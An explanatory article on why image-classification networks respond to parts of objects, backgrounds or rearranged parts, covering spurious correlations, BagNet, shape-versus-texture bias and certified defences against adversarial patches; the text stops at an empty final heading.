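# Why vision networks respond to parts of an object without the whole, and how this relates to spurious correlations

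## What would it mean for a network to respond only to a whole object?

Image classification programs take a picture and return a label for what it contains, such as "cat" or "truck". Since about 2012 the best of these programs have been neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants come from training on labelled pictures. They usually label an object correctly, but they often return the same label for a picture that shows only a piece of the object, its pieces rearranged, or just the surroundings where such objects are usually found. Researchers mostly study misleading surroundings as spurious correlations, which are statistical links in the training data that do not hold elsewhere, and they mostly study pieces and their order as shape perception. Whether these are one problem or several depends on what a correct response would be.

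### From pixels to a label

An image reaches a classifier as a block of whole numbers between 0 and 255. A colour picture 800 pixels wide and 600 high has 800 × 600 × 3 of them, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. In *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a lecture for Stanford's computer vision course, Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026) note that there is no obvious way to write out by hand the steps from these numbers to the word "cat", as one could for sorting a list. So engineers collect labelled examples and let an optimisation procedure set the classifier's weights. The simplest classifier multiplies every pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, using a separate set of weights for each class. Each sum is that class's raw score, called a logit. Deep networks process the image through many layers first, but they usually end in the same kind of weighted sum.

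In the lecture's three-class example, a picture of a cat produces logits of 3.2 for cat, 5.1 for car and −1.7 for frog. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each logit, giving 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18. It then divides each result by the total, giving probabilities of 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00, so the classifier wrongly labels the picture "car".

Softmax probabilities add up to one, so they compare the classes with each other but carry little information about whether any of them is present. Suppose an empty room produces a logit of 1.0 for cat and −3.0 for both car and frog. Softmax turns these into a 96% probability of cat, even though the cat logit is well below the 3.2 in the lecture's example, where car scored higher than cat. A classifier with only these three classes has no output for "none of these". Any test of whether a network responds to a missing object has to define a response,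 for example as a logit above some threshold, or as a "yes" from a model that takes both text and images when asked whether there is a cat.

A convolutional network (CNN) builds its features from small filters. *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that covers 5 × 5 pixels in three colours and so has 75 weights. The network slides the filter across a 32 × 32 image and at each position multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath, sums the products and adds a constant. The results form a 28 × 28 map of how well the filter's pattern matches at each position. Other filters make other maps, and the next layer slides its own filters over the whole stack of maps. Filters in the first layer often detect edges and colour contrasts, and deeper ones detect larger structures such as eyes.

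A unit's receptive field is the region of the image that can influence it. Each layer of filters *K* pixels wide adds *K* − 1 pixels to the receptive field's width, so after *L* layers it is 1 + *L*(*K* − 1) pixels wide. Ten layers of 3 × 3 filters reach 21 pixels. Spanning a 224-pixel image would take 112 such layers, so designers shrink the maps between layers instead. One common method, max pooling, keeps only the largest number in each 2 × 2 square, so the exact position of the match is lost.

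CNNs dominated computer vision until about 2020, when vision transformers (ViTs) began to take over. A ViT cuts the image into square patches, such as 256 patches of 14 × 14 pixels, and represents each patch by a list of numbers. An attention layer then replaces each list with a weighted sum of contributions from all the patches, with weights that depend on how similar the patches' features are (Trivedy, Almalki and Latecki, 2025, *Learning Object Focused Attention*). After one such layer, every output can depend on the entire input, whereas convolution needs many layers. Kira's Georgia Tech course, *Machine Learning Applications*, lists ViTs as the image-processing component of current vision-language models such as Qwen3-VL, which take in pictures and text together. But even a receptive field that covers the whole image only limits what can affect a unit's response, so a unit with a whole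 cat in its receptive field may still depend only on an ear.

### Average error and the cow on the beach

Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. In the cat, car and frog example, the loss is −log(0.13), or 2.04. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all the training images, which is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). This average doesn't measure how the network arrives at its answers. Using any feature that predicts the label in the training images can lower it, whether the feature is an animal's head or the grass under its feet.

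Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, illustrated the consequence with a thought experiment. Someone trains a CNN to tell cows from camels, using pictures in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. The network then fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches, because it has learned to classify green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. If nine in ten cow pictures are green and nine in ten camel pictures are beige, colour alone gives the right answer nine times in ten. (A network that used the animal's shape could do better still, so the average error cannot be the whole reason why training settles on the grass.)

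The example has a counterpart in real photographs. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, ran pictures of cows through Clarifai, a commercial image-tagging service. For a cow in a pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five tags were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For a third picture, also at the seaside, the closest tag to "cow" was "mammal".

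Three pictures are too few to show a general pattern, but Beery and colleagues also ran a larger test with images from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes. They trained a CNN on images from ten locations in the American Southwest, then tested it on new images from those locations and from nine others. The error rate over 15 animal classes was 19% at the familiar locations and 41% at the new ones, although the mix of animals was similar. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced the error rates to 8% and 20%, a larger gap in proportion. Background clearly matters here, but it is hard to attribute the whole gap to it, because the cameras and lighting also differ at new locations. Later models still have some of this weakness. *SwordBench* (2026) describes a collection of animal photographs on which CLIP, a family of models trained to match pictures with text,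 is significantly less accurate when the animals appear in unusual places, such as polar bears on grass.

A beach full of cows is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets later. Shifts come in many forms. The online textbook chapter D2L's *Environment and Distribution Shift* has a classifier train on photographs of cats and dogs and then face cartoons of them. What marks out the cow example is that one portion of the input changes its relation to the label while another portion keeps it. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) gives the usual definition. Split the input *x* into two portions, *x*ᶜ and *x*ˢ, and let *y* be the label. Then *x*ᶜ holds the core features and *x*ˢ the spurious ones if

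P_train(*x*ᶜ | *y*) = P_test(*x*ᶜ | *y*), but P_train(*x*ˢ | *y*) ≠ P_test(*x*ˢ | *y*).

Cows have the same shape on a beach as in a field, but fewer of the cows on a beach stand on grass. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, list background, texture and secondary objects as typical spurious features. Under this definition, whether a feature is spurious depends on the data the network is later used on, so a network that will only sort alpine photographs loses little by relying on grass.

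### Misses and false alarms

The cow on the beach is a miss, because the object is there and the network does not respond. The rule that green means cow also produces the opposite error, a false alarm, when the network sees an empty pasture. A network that responded to cats and nothing else would avoid both errors. A cat's presence would be sufficient for a response, which rules out misses, and necessary for one, which rules out false alarms. Ordinary test sets do little to test for false alarms. They check that the network does not answer "cat" to a picture of a dog or a truck, but they rarely include a pair of cat ears without the cat or an empty cat basket.

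Suppose a photograph shows a tabby on a windowsill, beside a cushion and a food bowl, and someone erases all of the cat except its ears. If a network still classifies the image as a cat, it is giving a part-only response.

Suppose the editor instead keeps every part of the original cat but rearranges them, putting the ears under the paws and the tail beside an eye. A network that classifies this image as a cat just as readily as the original has low configural sensitivity, meaning that its response depends on which parts are present and hardly at all on how they fit together. Trivedy and colleagues make the same distinction between local and configural properties of shape. They write that ears alone may be enough to identify a rabbit, but often are not, and that a configural property depends on both the parts and their arrangement.

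Finally, the editor removes the whole cat and paints in the wall behind it, leaving the cushion and the bowl. A network that still reports a cat is giving a context-only response. This error is easy to find in vision-language models. In *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), LLaVA-1.6-7B reported an absent object in 56–65% of test images built to contain only the cues that usually accompany it.

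These errors can occur separately. A network that ignored all backgrounds would correctly detect no cat on the empty windowsill. It could still mistake the loose ears or the jumble for a cat, because ears and paws are parts of a cat rather than background like the cushion. A network that required several cat parts, anywhere in the image, would reject the loose ears but accept the jumble.

If a network must choose between cat, car and frog, "cat" is the best answer for a picture of a cat's ears, or of a cat in pieces. That answer is clearly wrong only when the question is whether a cat is there and "no" is a possible reply. The choice between probabilities, logits and yes-or-no questions therefore affects what an experiment can establish.

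### A hidden cat and an absent one

A network that recognises a cat from its ears is correct when the rest of the cat is behind a sofa, and one that didn't respond would miss a cat that is there. Li and colleagues list occlusion, where one thing blocks the view of another, among the everyday challenges of image classification and illustrate it with photographs of half-hidden cats. "Responding to the whole object" can't sensibly mean responding only when every part is visible, because no photograph would qualify. *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks* (Peters and Kriegeskorte, 2021) points out that objects always hide their own backs. The object therefore has to be whole in the scene, even if the picture shows only part of it.

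The ears above the sofa and the ears above the bare sill may match pixel for pixel, so the difference has to come from the rest of the image. The sofa could be hiding a head and body, whereas the space where the head should be on the sill is visible and contains no head. To avoid both misses and false alarms, a network would have to use the region next to the ears and treat an obstacle differently from an empty space. If someone crops the photograph tightly around the ears, the image no longer shows whether they were attached to a cat, and it seems unfair to score either answer as an error. A clean test of a part-only response therefore needs an image in which the missing parts would be visible if they existed.

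People can recognize objects that are mostly hidden. In *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion* (2017), they were about 80% accurate when they could see only about 35% of each object, in randomly chosen parts. In *A role for recurrent processing in object completion* (2014), Tang, Buia and colleagues recorded from 1,699 electrodes in the brains of 18 epilepsy patients. Responses along the visual cortex still distinguished between objects when only 9–25% of an object was visible, but they arrived about 100 milliseconds later than for whole objects. In a separate experiment, flashing a mask about 75 milliseconds after the picture impaired recognition of partial objects but not of whole ones. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that completing an object needs recurrent processing, in which signals circulate within the visual system, whereas a standard CNN makes only a single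 forward pass.

Those experiments measure how rarely people miss an object that is there. Better evidence of how people use the arrangement of parts comes from amodal completion, the perception of a partly covered object as continuing behind whatever covers it. Peters and Kriegeskorte review priming experiments, in which one picture changes the response to the next. A partly covered object primes people as its complete form does, not as its visible fragments do. This suggests that human recognition uses both the parts and how they fit together. Peters and Kriegeskorte write that feedforward CNNs instead "represent things as stuff", meaning as summary statistics of the kind that describe a texture. People also make mistakes when completing objects. When a box covers part of a repeating pattern of horses, they may perceive one impossibly long horse behind it, because the local cues at the edges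 of the box outweigh both the pattern and what they know about horses.

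## How can a network name an object from local parts alone?

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built a network called BagNet that cannot detect how distant parts of an object fit together, yet still labelled most photographs correctly. BagNet is useful for comparison with ordinary networks because its behaviour is easier to work out.

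### Scoring patches and averaging

The name comes from the bag-of-features method, the most successful approach to large-scale object recognition before deep learning. The method adapts a way of sorting documents by how often each word occurs, ignoring word order. For pictures, a program groups small image fragments into a vocabulary of "visual words", counts them and passes the counts to a classifier. The best such programs reached about 75% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images for which the right label is among the five highest-scoring labels.

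BagNet keeps this scheme but learns its features from the training images. Brendel and Bethge started from ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer CNN, and replaced most of its 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters. A 1 × 1 filter does not enlarge the receptive field, so each unit in the last convolutional layer depends on only a small square of the image, even though the network is still deep. They trained versions with squares 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide.

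The network first turns each square patch into a list of 2,048 numbers. From this list, a linear classifier calculates the patch's own score for "bicycle", "flamingo" and every other class. The network then averages each class's scores over all the patches, and these averages are the image's logits. If *hᵢ* is the list for patch *i*, *w*_c the weights for class *c* and *N* the number of patches, then, leaving out a constant,

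logit_c = (1/*N*) Σᵢ *w*_c · *hᵢ*.

Moving a patch to another place only changes the order of the terms in the sum, so the arrangement of patches can't affect the result. Arrangement inside a patch still matters, and a 33-pixel patch may be large enough to hold an eye next to a beak. (Cutting up a real photograph also creates new patches along the cuts, so BagNet's answer to a jumbled picture can still change somewhat.)

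With 17-pixel patches, each covering about 0.6% of a 224-pixel image, BagNet reached 80.5% top-5 accuracy, about the level of AlexNet, the CNN whose success in 2012 drew most of the field to deep learning. With 33-pixel patches it reached 87.6%. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports top-1 accuracy, which counts only the highest-scoring label, of 41%, 55% and 61% for the three versions. An ordinary ResNet-50 gets about 76%, so restricting the network to small patches does lower accuracy. In the same paper, none of the three BagNets scored above 6% on a test that depends on how parts are arranged.

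Because each patch has its own scores, Brendel and Bethge could see which patches counted most for a class. The evidence for flamingos came mostly from beaks, so stork beaks also counted as evidence for flamingos. The network identified book jackets by their printed text, and text on t-shirts and websites led it to mistake those for book jackets. Evidence for one class of fish often came from the fingers of the person holding it. In a photograph of a cleaver, the edges of some cucumber slices resembled the edge of an apple, and the network labeled the photograph "Granny Smith".

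The exact size of the patch scores mattered little. When Brendel and Bethge replaced each score with a 1 if it passed a threshold and a 0 if it didn't, top-5 accuracy stayed within 3–4% of the original for some thresholds. A network can therefore recognize a bicycle almost as well by counting the patches that look like part of one.

### Five wheels and no bicycle

Brendel and Bethge point out that a picture of five unconnected wheels would give such a network more evidence for "bicycle" than a normal photograph of a bicycle would. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each part fits into one patch, and that a wheel gives 4 points of evidence for "bicycle", a frame 3, a saddle 2 and any other patch 0.

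| Picture | Total evidence for "bicycle" |
|---|---|
| Ordinary bicycle | 4 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 13 |
| The same parts, scattered | 4 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 13 |
| Frame and saddle without wheels | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Five loose wheels | 5 × 4 = 20 |

These numbers are only illustrative. BagNet averages instead of adding, but the number of patches is the same for every picture of a given size, so the ranking doesn't change.

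The scattered bicycle and the five wheels show separate weaknesses. The scattered bicycle scores 13 because the network discards positions. The wheels score 20 because the network also adds up evidence linearly, so a fifth wheel adds as much to the score as the first. A different classifier could use the same unordered patches but require at least one frame and at least one wheel. It would reject the five wheels and still accept the scattered bicycle. BagNet's linear classifier cannot impose that requirement. Lowering the weight for wheels would make it miss bicycles whose frames are hidden, and as long as that weight is positive, enough wheels will pass any threshold.

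Negative evidence doesn't help much either, because a patch of bare wall where the frame should be looks the same as one beside a complete bicycle and must get the same score. No single patch shows that a part is missing. To detect that, a network has to relate the wheel to what is next to it, as section 1's test with the cat's ears on the windowsill requires.

The five wheels raise the bicycle logit even though no bicycle is there. Whether the network would label the image "bicycle" also depends on the other classes, and the wheels would presumably raise the logit for "unicycle" as well.

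### How similar were ordinary networks?

The formula for BagNet's logits also holds for many ordinary classifiers. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, shows this for any network that averages its final feature map over all positions and then applies a linear classifier, as modern CNNs and many transformers do. Applying the classifier at each position and then averaging gives the same result, so the image's logits equal the average of the local logits.

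This doesn't make every such network a bag of small parts, because the features being averaged may themselves depend on most of the image. BagNet's score for a wheel depends only on the pixels around the wheel. In ResNet-50 the receptive field of a final unit is 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the usual input image, so the score at the wheel's position may already depend on whether there is a frame. Karjauv's measurements illustrate the difference. In two transformer-based classifiers, at least one position outside the object's bounding box got the object's label in about 90% of images. Covering up the object reduced this to 36–38%, which suggests that most of this evidence in the background had spread there from the object. In three CNNs the share fell less, from 35–55% to 25–35%. (The covering itself makes the images unusual, so the exact figures deserve some caution.)

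The formula doesn't determine how much an ordinary network uses the relations between parts, so this has to be tested by experiment. Brendel and Bethge ran several experiments, mostly on VGG-16, a popular 16-layer CNN from 2014. The simplest compared its logits with BagNet's on the same images. The correlation was 0.70 for 9-pixel patches, 0.79 for 17-pixel and 0.88 for 33-pixel. They call this only a first hint, and it's a fairly weak one, because both networks learned from the same photographs and labels and both are usually right. Their logits would correlate to some degree even if one network relied on outlines and the other on textures.

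Their masking experiment tests the mechanism more directly. If evidence is additive, hiding several distant patches together should lower the logit by the sum of the drops from hiding each one alone. In the bicycle example, hiding the front wheel lowers the logit by 4 and hiding the frame lowers it by 3, so hiding both lowers it by 7. Suppose another network adds a bonus of 6 when the front wheel is joined to the frame. Hiding the wheel then lowers the logit by 10 and hiding the frame lowers it by 9, but hiding both lowers it by 13 rather than 19, because the bonus is lost only once. Brendel and Bethge divided images into a grid, replaced every second patch in every second row with its average colour, and compared the joint effect with the sum of the single effects. For VGG-16, the joint effect closely matched the sum once the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart.

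This is decent evidence that VGG-16 combined distant parts in a nearly additive way, but the agreement is a high correlation across images, which would be perfect even if the joint effect were always two-thirds of the sum. A network could also add up its evidence and still be sensitive to position, for example by giving a wheel more weight at the bottom of the picture than at the top.

To test whether the position of features matters, Brendel and Bethge used a texture synthesis algorithm to generate images in which the features of a CNN's hidden layers occur together about as often as in the original photograph, but in different places. The results look like scrambled textures of the object. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% on the original images to 79.4% on the scrambled ones, while people, according to Brendel and Bethge, find the scrambled ones much harder to recognise. The comparison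 favours the network, since the algorithm preserves the kind of statistics that a CNN computes and was not designed to preserve what people use. Still, a network that depended heavily on overall shape should have lost far more than eleven points.

They also tested whether ordinary networks depend on the same patches. They hid the 100 small squares, about 13% of the image, that BagNet's scores marked as most important. VGG-16's average probability for its leading class dropped to between 0.15 and 0.19, depending on the version of BagNet. The best of four standard methods for locating important pixels lowered it about as much, although those methods used VGG-16's internals and BagNet did not.

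### Deeper networks and the limits of resemblance

The same experiments gave weaker results for newer networks. Masking the squares that BagNet picked out left ResNet-50 with a probability of 0.26–0.29 for its leading class, and the deeper ResNet-152 with 0.37–0.39. In the additivity test, deeper and more accurate networks showed stronger interactions between distant patches. The texture test couldn't be run on ResNets because its synthesis algorithm doesn't work with them, for reasons nobody fully understood at the time. Brendel and Bethge concluded that many networks trained on ImageNet follow a similar strategy "at least in part", and that VGG-16 is especially close to it.

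Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, tested more directly whether networks use the arrangement of parts. Shuffling pieces of a photograph damages the parts along the cuts, so they shuffled features inside the network instead. They trained a base CNN with a limited receptive field, froze it, and fed its feature map into a second CNN that could combine features from across the image. If arrangement carried no useful information, the second network should do just as well when the positions in the feature map were shuffled.

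On ImageNet and on a set of animal photographs, the second network improved accuracy slightly when the features were in their proper places and not at all when they were shuffled. On line drawings, which have no texture, it improved accuracy a lot, and shuffling removed much of that gain. CNNs can therefore learn to use spatial relations, and seem to do so where local texture isn't enough. The effect of shuffling also varied between ImageNet classes. When Farahat and colleagues shuffled the features of an already trained network built on 11-pixel patches, some classes kept 91% of their score and others kept 5%. Zebras and brain corals were among the least affected classes, while water towers and horse carts were among the most affected.

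These results contradict the idea that CNNs are simply bags of local features, but they don't show that CNNs use the whole object. Even for the drawings, widening the base network's receptive field beyond 47 pixels had a limited effect, and Farahat and colleagues found no sign that the networks captured an object's global shape. The networks apparently used the arrangement of small parts to build medium-sized ones. Those medium-sized parts could then serve as evidence on their own, which may be why the network with the largest receptive field could recognise objects from *smaller* crops of the image than the network with the smallest.

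Training also makes a difference. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, cut images into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces, each about 37 pixels wide. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 28% of its original accuracy. The same architecture with a modern training recipe kept 62%, and people kept 76%. Most 33-pixel squares in a shuffled picture straddle a cut, so even BagNet would lose accuracy, and the 28% doesn't prove that the ResNet-50 with basic training relied on arrangement. Burgert and colleagues interpret the drop as dependence on local shape, which modern training reduces. Whichever explanation is right, VGG-16's behaviour in 2019 is a poor guide to a network trained today.

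BagNet proved in 2019 that local parts are *sufficient* for high accuracy on ImageNet. A network can reach 87% top-5 accuracy without learning what whole objects look like. But BagNet's success doesn't show that other networks reach their answers in the same way. An additive network and one that checks for a connected frame would give similar logits to nearly every bicycle in ImageNet, because nearly every bicycle there is in one piece. Only unusual images, such as the five wheels, could distinguish the two networks. In Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*, Kriegeskorte says that current architectures allow networks to combine local features into global shapes, but that ordinary training on standard images doesn't automatically make them do so.

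Editing images can show more than comparing outputs. In *Patch Shortcuts*, Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues trained a BagNet and a separate ResNet-50 to decide whether street scenes contained a car. They searched for patches that BagNet counted as strong evidence for "car" but that showed other things, such as rubbish bins, kerbs or parts of buildings. Then they pasted each patch into other positions in the same car-free picture. The rate of false "car" answers rose from 10% to 20% for the ResNet-50 and from 37% to 65% for BagNet. The patches selected using BagNet made the ResNet-50 wrongly answer "car" at an average of 21 of 198 positions, compared with about 12 for patches chosen at random from areas without cars.

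So the two networks shared some misleading local cues, although only their task and training data connected them. But pasted patches fooled the ResNet-50 mainly in the lower part of the picture, where cars usually drive, and hardly ever above street level, so it was not a pure bag-of-features model.

### Stickers that outweigh the scene

In the bicycle example, wheels were the strongest evidence available, but averaging doesn't cap any pattern's score, so another pattern could score 40 or 400. An attacker can design such a pattern, called an adversarial patch, to carry extreme evidence for a chosen class. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) printed one as a sticker and laid it on a table next to a banana, and the classifier's output changed from "banana" to "toaster". Their patches were far more effective than a picture of a real toaster. Brown, Mané and colleagues suggest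 that the network learns to pick out the most conspicuous item because each training image has only one correct label, even if it shows several things, and that the patch works because it is more conspicuous to the network than any real object.

*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) measured how such an attack affects ResNet-50's local predictions. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, patches covering 3% of the pixels made 99.1% of the final answers wrong, but only 56% of the local predictions. The other 44% were still correct, but were outweighed in the average by extremely large logits at the positions the patch affected. *Defending against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) likewise found that patches designed to work on any image usually produce feature vectors with very large norms.

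Xiang and colleagues identify the large receptive field as the other weakness. A small sticker lies within the receptive field of most of ResNet-50's final units and can influence many of them at once. In a network like BagNet its reach is strictly limited. If the sticker is *p* pixels wide, the receptive field *r* pixels wide and neighbouring receptive fields *s* pixels apart, the sticker can affect a block of at most

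⌈(*p* + *r* − 1)/*s*⌉

positions in each direction, where the brackets mean rounding up. A sticker covering 2% of a 224-pixel image is about 32 pixels wide. With 17-pixel patches spaced 8 pixels apart, it reaches at most (32 + 17 − 1)/8 = 6 positions in each direction, or 36 of the 676 in the whole image.

This limit alone doesn't protect the network. If the right class leads by 2 points at each of the other 640 positions, a total of 1,280, the sticker can still change the answer by giving its own class a lead of 36 points at each of its 36 positions, a total of 1,296. A defence also has to limit how much each position can contribute. *Clipped BagNet* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) squeezes every local logit into the range from −1 to 1. At each affected position, the attacker can then push the right class down to −1 and a rival up to 1, which gives the rival a lead of at most 2 points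 there and at most 72 across all 36 positions. If the right class leads by more than 72 at the unaffected positions, no sticker of that size in that place can change the answer.

Such a guarantee is called a certificate. It holds for one image and for stickers up to a stated size. The defender obtains it by checking every position a sticker could take. Unlike most earlier defences, it covers attackers who know exactly how the defence works.

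PatchGuard replaces the squeezing with a step that removes suspicious evidence. For each class, it sets negative local logits to zero, deletes the block of positions with the most evidence for that class, and adds up the rest. If the sticker's block holds the most evidence for a false class, the defence deletes it. Otherwise, the defence deletes a block of genuine evidence for that class worth at least as much, so in both cases the false class can't end up with more than it already had outside the sticker. The right class may lose everything under the sticker and also the block that the defence deletes. If its remaining total still exceeds the upper limit for every other class, wherever the sticker might be, PatchGuard certifies the image.

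On ImageNet, PatchGuard with 17-pixel patches classified 55.1% of unaltered images correctly and certified 32.3% of images against stickers covering 1% of the pixels. Against stickers covering 3%, it certified 19.7%, compared with 3.1% for Clipped BagNet. On the ten-class subset, PatchGuard certified 89% against the smallest stickers. Other defences from this period also rely on small receptive fields. *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2021) describes a network similar to BagNet, and *DetectorGuard* (2021) combines BagNet with clipping to protect object detectors, which locate objects as well as name them.

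BagNet loses accuracy by looking only at small patches, and later defences have mostly tried to avoid that loss. *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes the main alternative, PatchCleanser, which covers different parts of the image in turn and runs an ordinary, accurate classifier on each version. The answers usually agree for an unaltered photograph but tend to disagree if there is a sticker, because at least one of the covers hides it completely and lets the classifier give the correct answer. PatchCleanser lowers accuracy on ImageNet by only about one percentage point, but such defences can need 10 to 100 times as much computation as an undefended network. The PatchCURE method is a compromise in which layers with small receptive fields process the image once, and layers with large ones then process several masked copies of the result.

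*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of network runs needed when masking the image itself. PatchCleanser applies its covers in pairs, so with *n* covers the number of runs can grow as *n*². CertMask arranges the covers so that every possible sticker lies completely under a chosen number of them, and needs only one round, with runs proportional to *n*. It certified up to 13.4 percentage points more images than PatchCleanser, with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered images.

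Masking defences rely on a network that can name an object from the parts left visible, though the network no longer has to be restricted to local parts. If a classifier needed every part of a bicycle to be visible, its answer would change whenever a mask hid the saddle, and the defence could not distinguish that change from the effect of a sticker.

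## Do networks notice when an object's parts are rearranged or missing?

BagNet ignores where its image patches lie, so it scores a bicycle with scattered parts about as highly as an intact one. Ordinary networks could use the arrangement of parts, and researchers have tested whether they do by showing them objects with displaced, distorted or missing parts. CNNs trained only on ImageNet have mostly done badly on these tests. The best transformers, trained on much larger image collections, can use the arrangement of parts, and in one test they perform nearly as well as people. Vision-language models released in 2026 still often fail to detect a missing leg or ear.

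### Silhouettes and glass animals

In a photograph of a leopard, the shape and the spots both point to the right label, so accuracy on photographs can't show which of them a network uses. To separate the two, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, filled 40 silhouettes with the surface of a different object, such as a teapot with the dimples of a golf ball. They tested VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16. Its first choice matched the shape in 5 pictures and the surface in 4, and on average it ranked the label for the shape 209th out of 1,000. A later paper from the same group, *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, summarises this by saying that the networks "classified based on texture", but VGG-19 usually recognised neither the texture nor the shape.

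The networks did little better on pictures without a second object's surface. VGG-19 and the older AlexNet both got their first choice wrong for all 20 glass figurines (VGG-19 labelled a glass goose "web site") and all 40 outline drawings. Solid black silhouettes were easier, and VGG-19 had the right label among its top five for 20 of 40. When Baker and colleagues coloured the same silhouettes red, the number fell to 9, and "fire engine" appeared among the top five for a red cannon. VGG-19 could evidently use contours to some extent, but a colour change that would hardly bother a person disrupted its recognition.

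The network's wrong answers suggested which features it was using. For a simplified bear drawn with mostly straight edges, its top labels included "warplane", "stretcher" and "studio couch". Warplanes, unlike real bears, have many straight edges. Baker and colleagues proposed that the network responds to short stretches of contour, such as the claw of a hammer, and hardly at all to how they fit together.

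Baker and colleagues took six silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognised, including a camel, a violin and a hammer, and rearranged their parts. VGG-19 still ranked the correct label in its top five for five of the six. Ten students who saw each picture for one second named 23% of the scrambled objects, compared with 97% of intact ones. The researchers then gave the same six objects sawtooth edges while keeping their overall shape. VGG-19 didn't rank the correct label in its top five for any of them, while another ten students named 92%.

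This striking reversal rests on only six pictures. Scrambling did have some effect, since the right label's probability was on average 2.26 times higher for the intact silhouettes. The jagged edge removed a useful cue but also added a misleading one. VGG-19 often answered with poodles and other curly-haired dogs, so it may have treated the teeth as fur. The comparison with people is also not quite even. The students could write whatever they liked, and all of them remarked that the scrambled objects were not real examples, whereas VGG-19 had to divide its probability among 1,000 labels, none of which describes a scrambled object.

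Two years earlier, Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*. They showed three CNNs 61 drawings of everyday objects. The networks correctly named 80–90% of the drawings in colour, about 15 percentage points fewer in greyscale, and about 30 points fewer again as silhouettes. They still named roughly 40% of the silhouettes, whereas guessing among the labels would give about 0.1%. People also did considerably worse on the silhouettes than on the coloured drawings, though they still beat the networks.

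Kubilius and colleagues then tested which shapes the networks treat as similar. They used nine invented shapes that differed in proportions (tall, square or wide) and in character (spiky, smooth or cube-like). People group such shapes by character, and so did the upper layers of most of the CNNs. Simpler vision programs grouped them by how many pixels they shared. In another test, with letters from six invented fonts, the CNNs matched human similarity judgements as well as the noise in the human data allowed.

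The silhouette scores from 2016 and 2018 hardly conflict, and much of the disagreement is about what to call "shape". A network can detect spikiness from a short stretch of contour, so Baker and colleagues' hypothesis would predict that networks group shapes by spikiness. None of these 2016 tests moved the parts of a familiar object.

In 2022 Baker and James Elder of York University rearranged objects' parts in a way that disturbs the outline less than scrambling does. They cut silhouettes across the middle, flipped the lower half left to right and rejoined the halves. A bear in profile would end up with its hind legs under its head, but almost every stretch of its contour would be intact. Baker (2022) labels this condition "Frankenstein", alongside "whole" and "fragmented", in the data release for *Deep Learning Models Fail to Capture the Holistic Nature of Human Shape Perception*. The networks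 were insensitive to the change. According to AZoLifeSciences' *DCNNs are insensitive to object configuration* (2022), modifications meant to make the networks' training and structure more brain-like didn't help, and no network accurately predicted people's answers from trial to trial. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues point out that the flip does nothing to a symmetrical object and that a black silhouette can hide small differences in arrangement.

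### A cat with elephant skin

The best-known measure of shape use comes from Robert Geirhos and colleagues, who made photographs in which one object's shape carries another's texture, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People choose the shape about 95% of the time. A standard ResNet-50 goes with the texture in 70–80% of cases. The usual summary is a network's shape bias, which counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

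shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

This ratio can rise without any improvement in shape recognition. Suppose a network sees 100 such pictures and names the shape in 30, the texture in 60 and something else in 10. Its shape bias is 30/90, or 33%. Further training then damages its response to texture, so that it names the shape in 30 pictures, the texture in 10 and something else in 60. Its shape bias is now 30/40, or 75%, although it recognises only as many shapes as before.

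Doshi and colleagues found signs that this happens in practice. In the standard pictures, the conflicting texture also fills the background. When they removed it from the background but not the object, shape bias rose substantially across 86 models, though the models themselves were unchanged. Their measure of shape bias corrects for accuracy, so the problem is not confined to the simple ratio. The increase was about as large as that from training on stylised images, in which artificial textures replace the real ones so that a network has to rely on shape.

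The more recent *Semantic Apertures* (Vadaei, Shirian and Sabokrou, 2026) tests shape recognition on its own by reducing the objects in 600 ImageNet photographs to their rims and main internal edges, drawn in black on grey. An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 32.2% of these shapes, compared with 21.3% for one trained on stylised images and 12.4% for one trained to resist adversarial attacks. Both kinds of training are known for raising shape bias. These two networks were also less accurate on the original photographs, but by a much smaller proportion, so general weakness doesn't explain all of the difference.

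### Sixteen pieces, two animals

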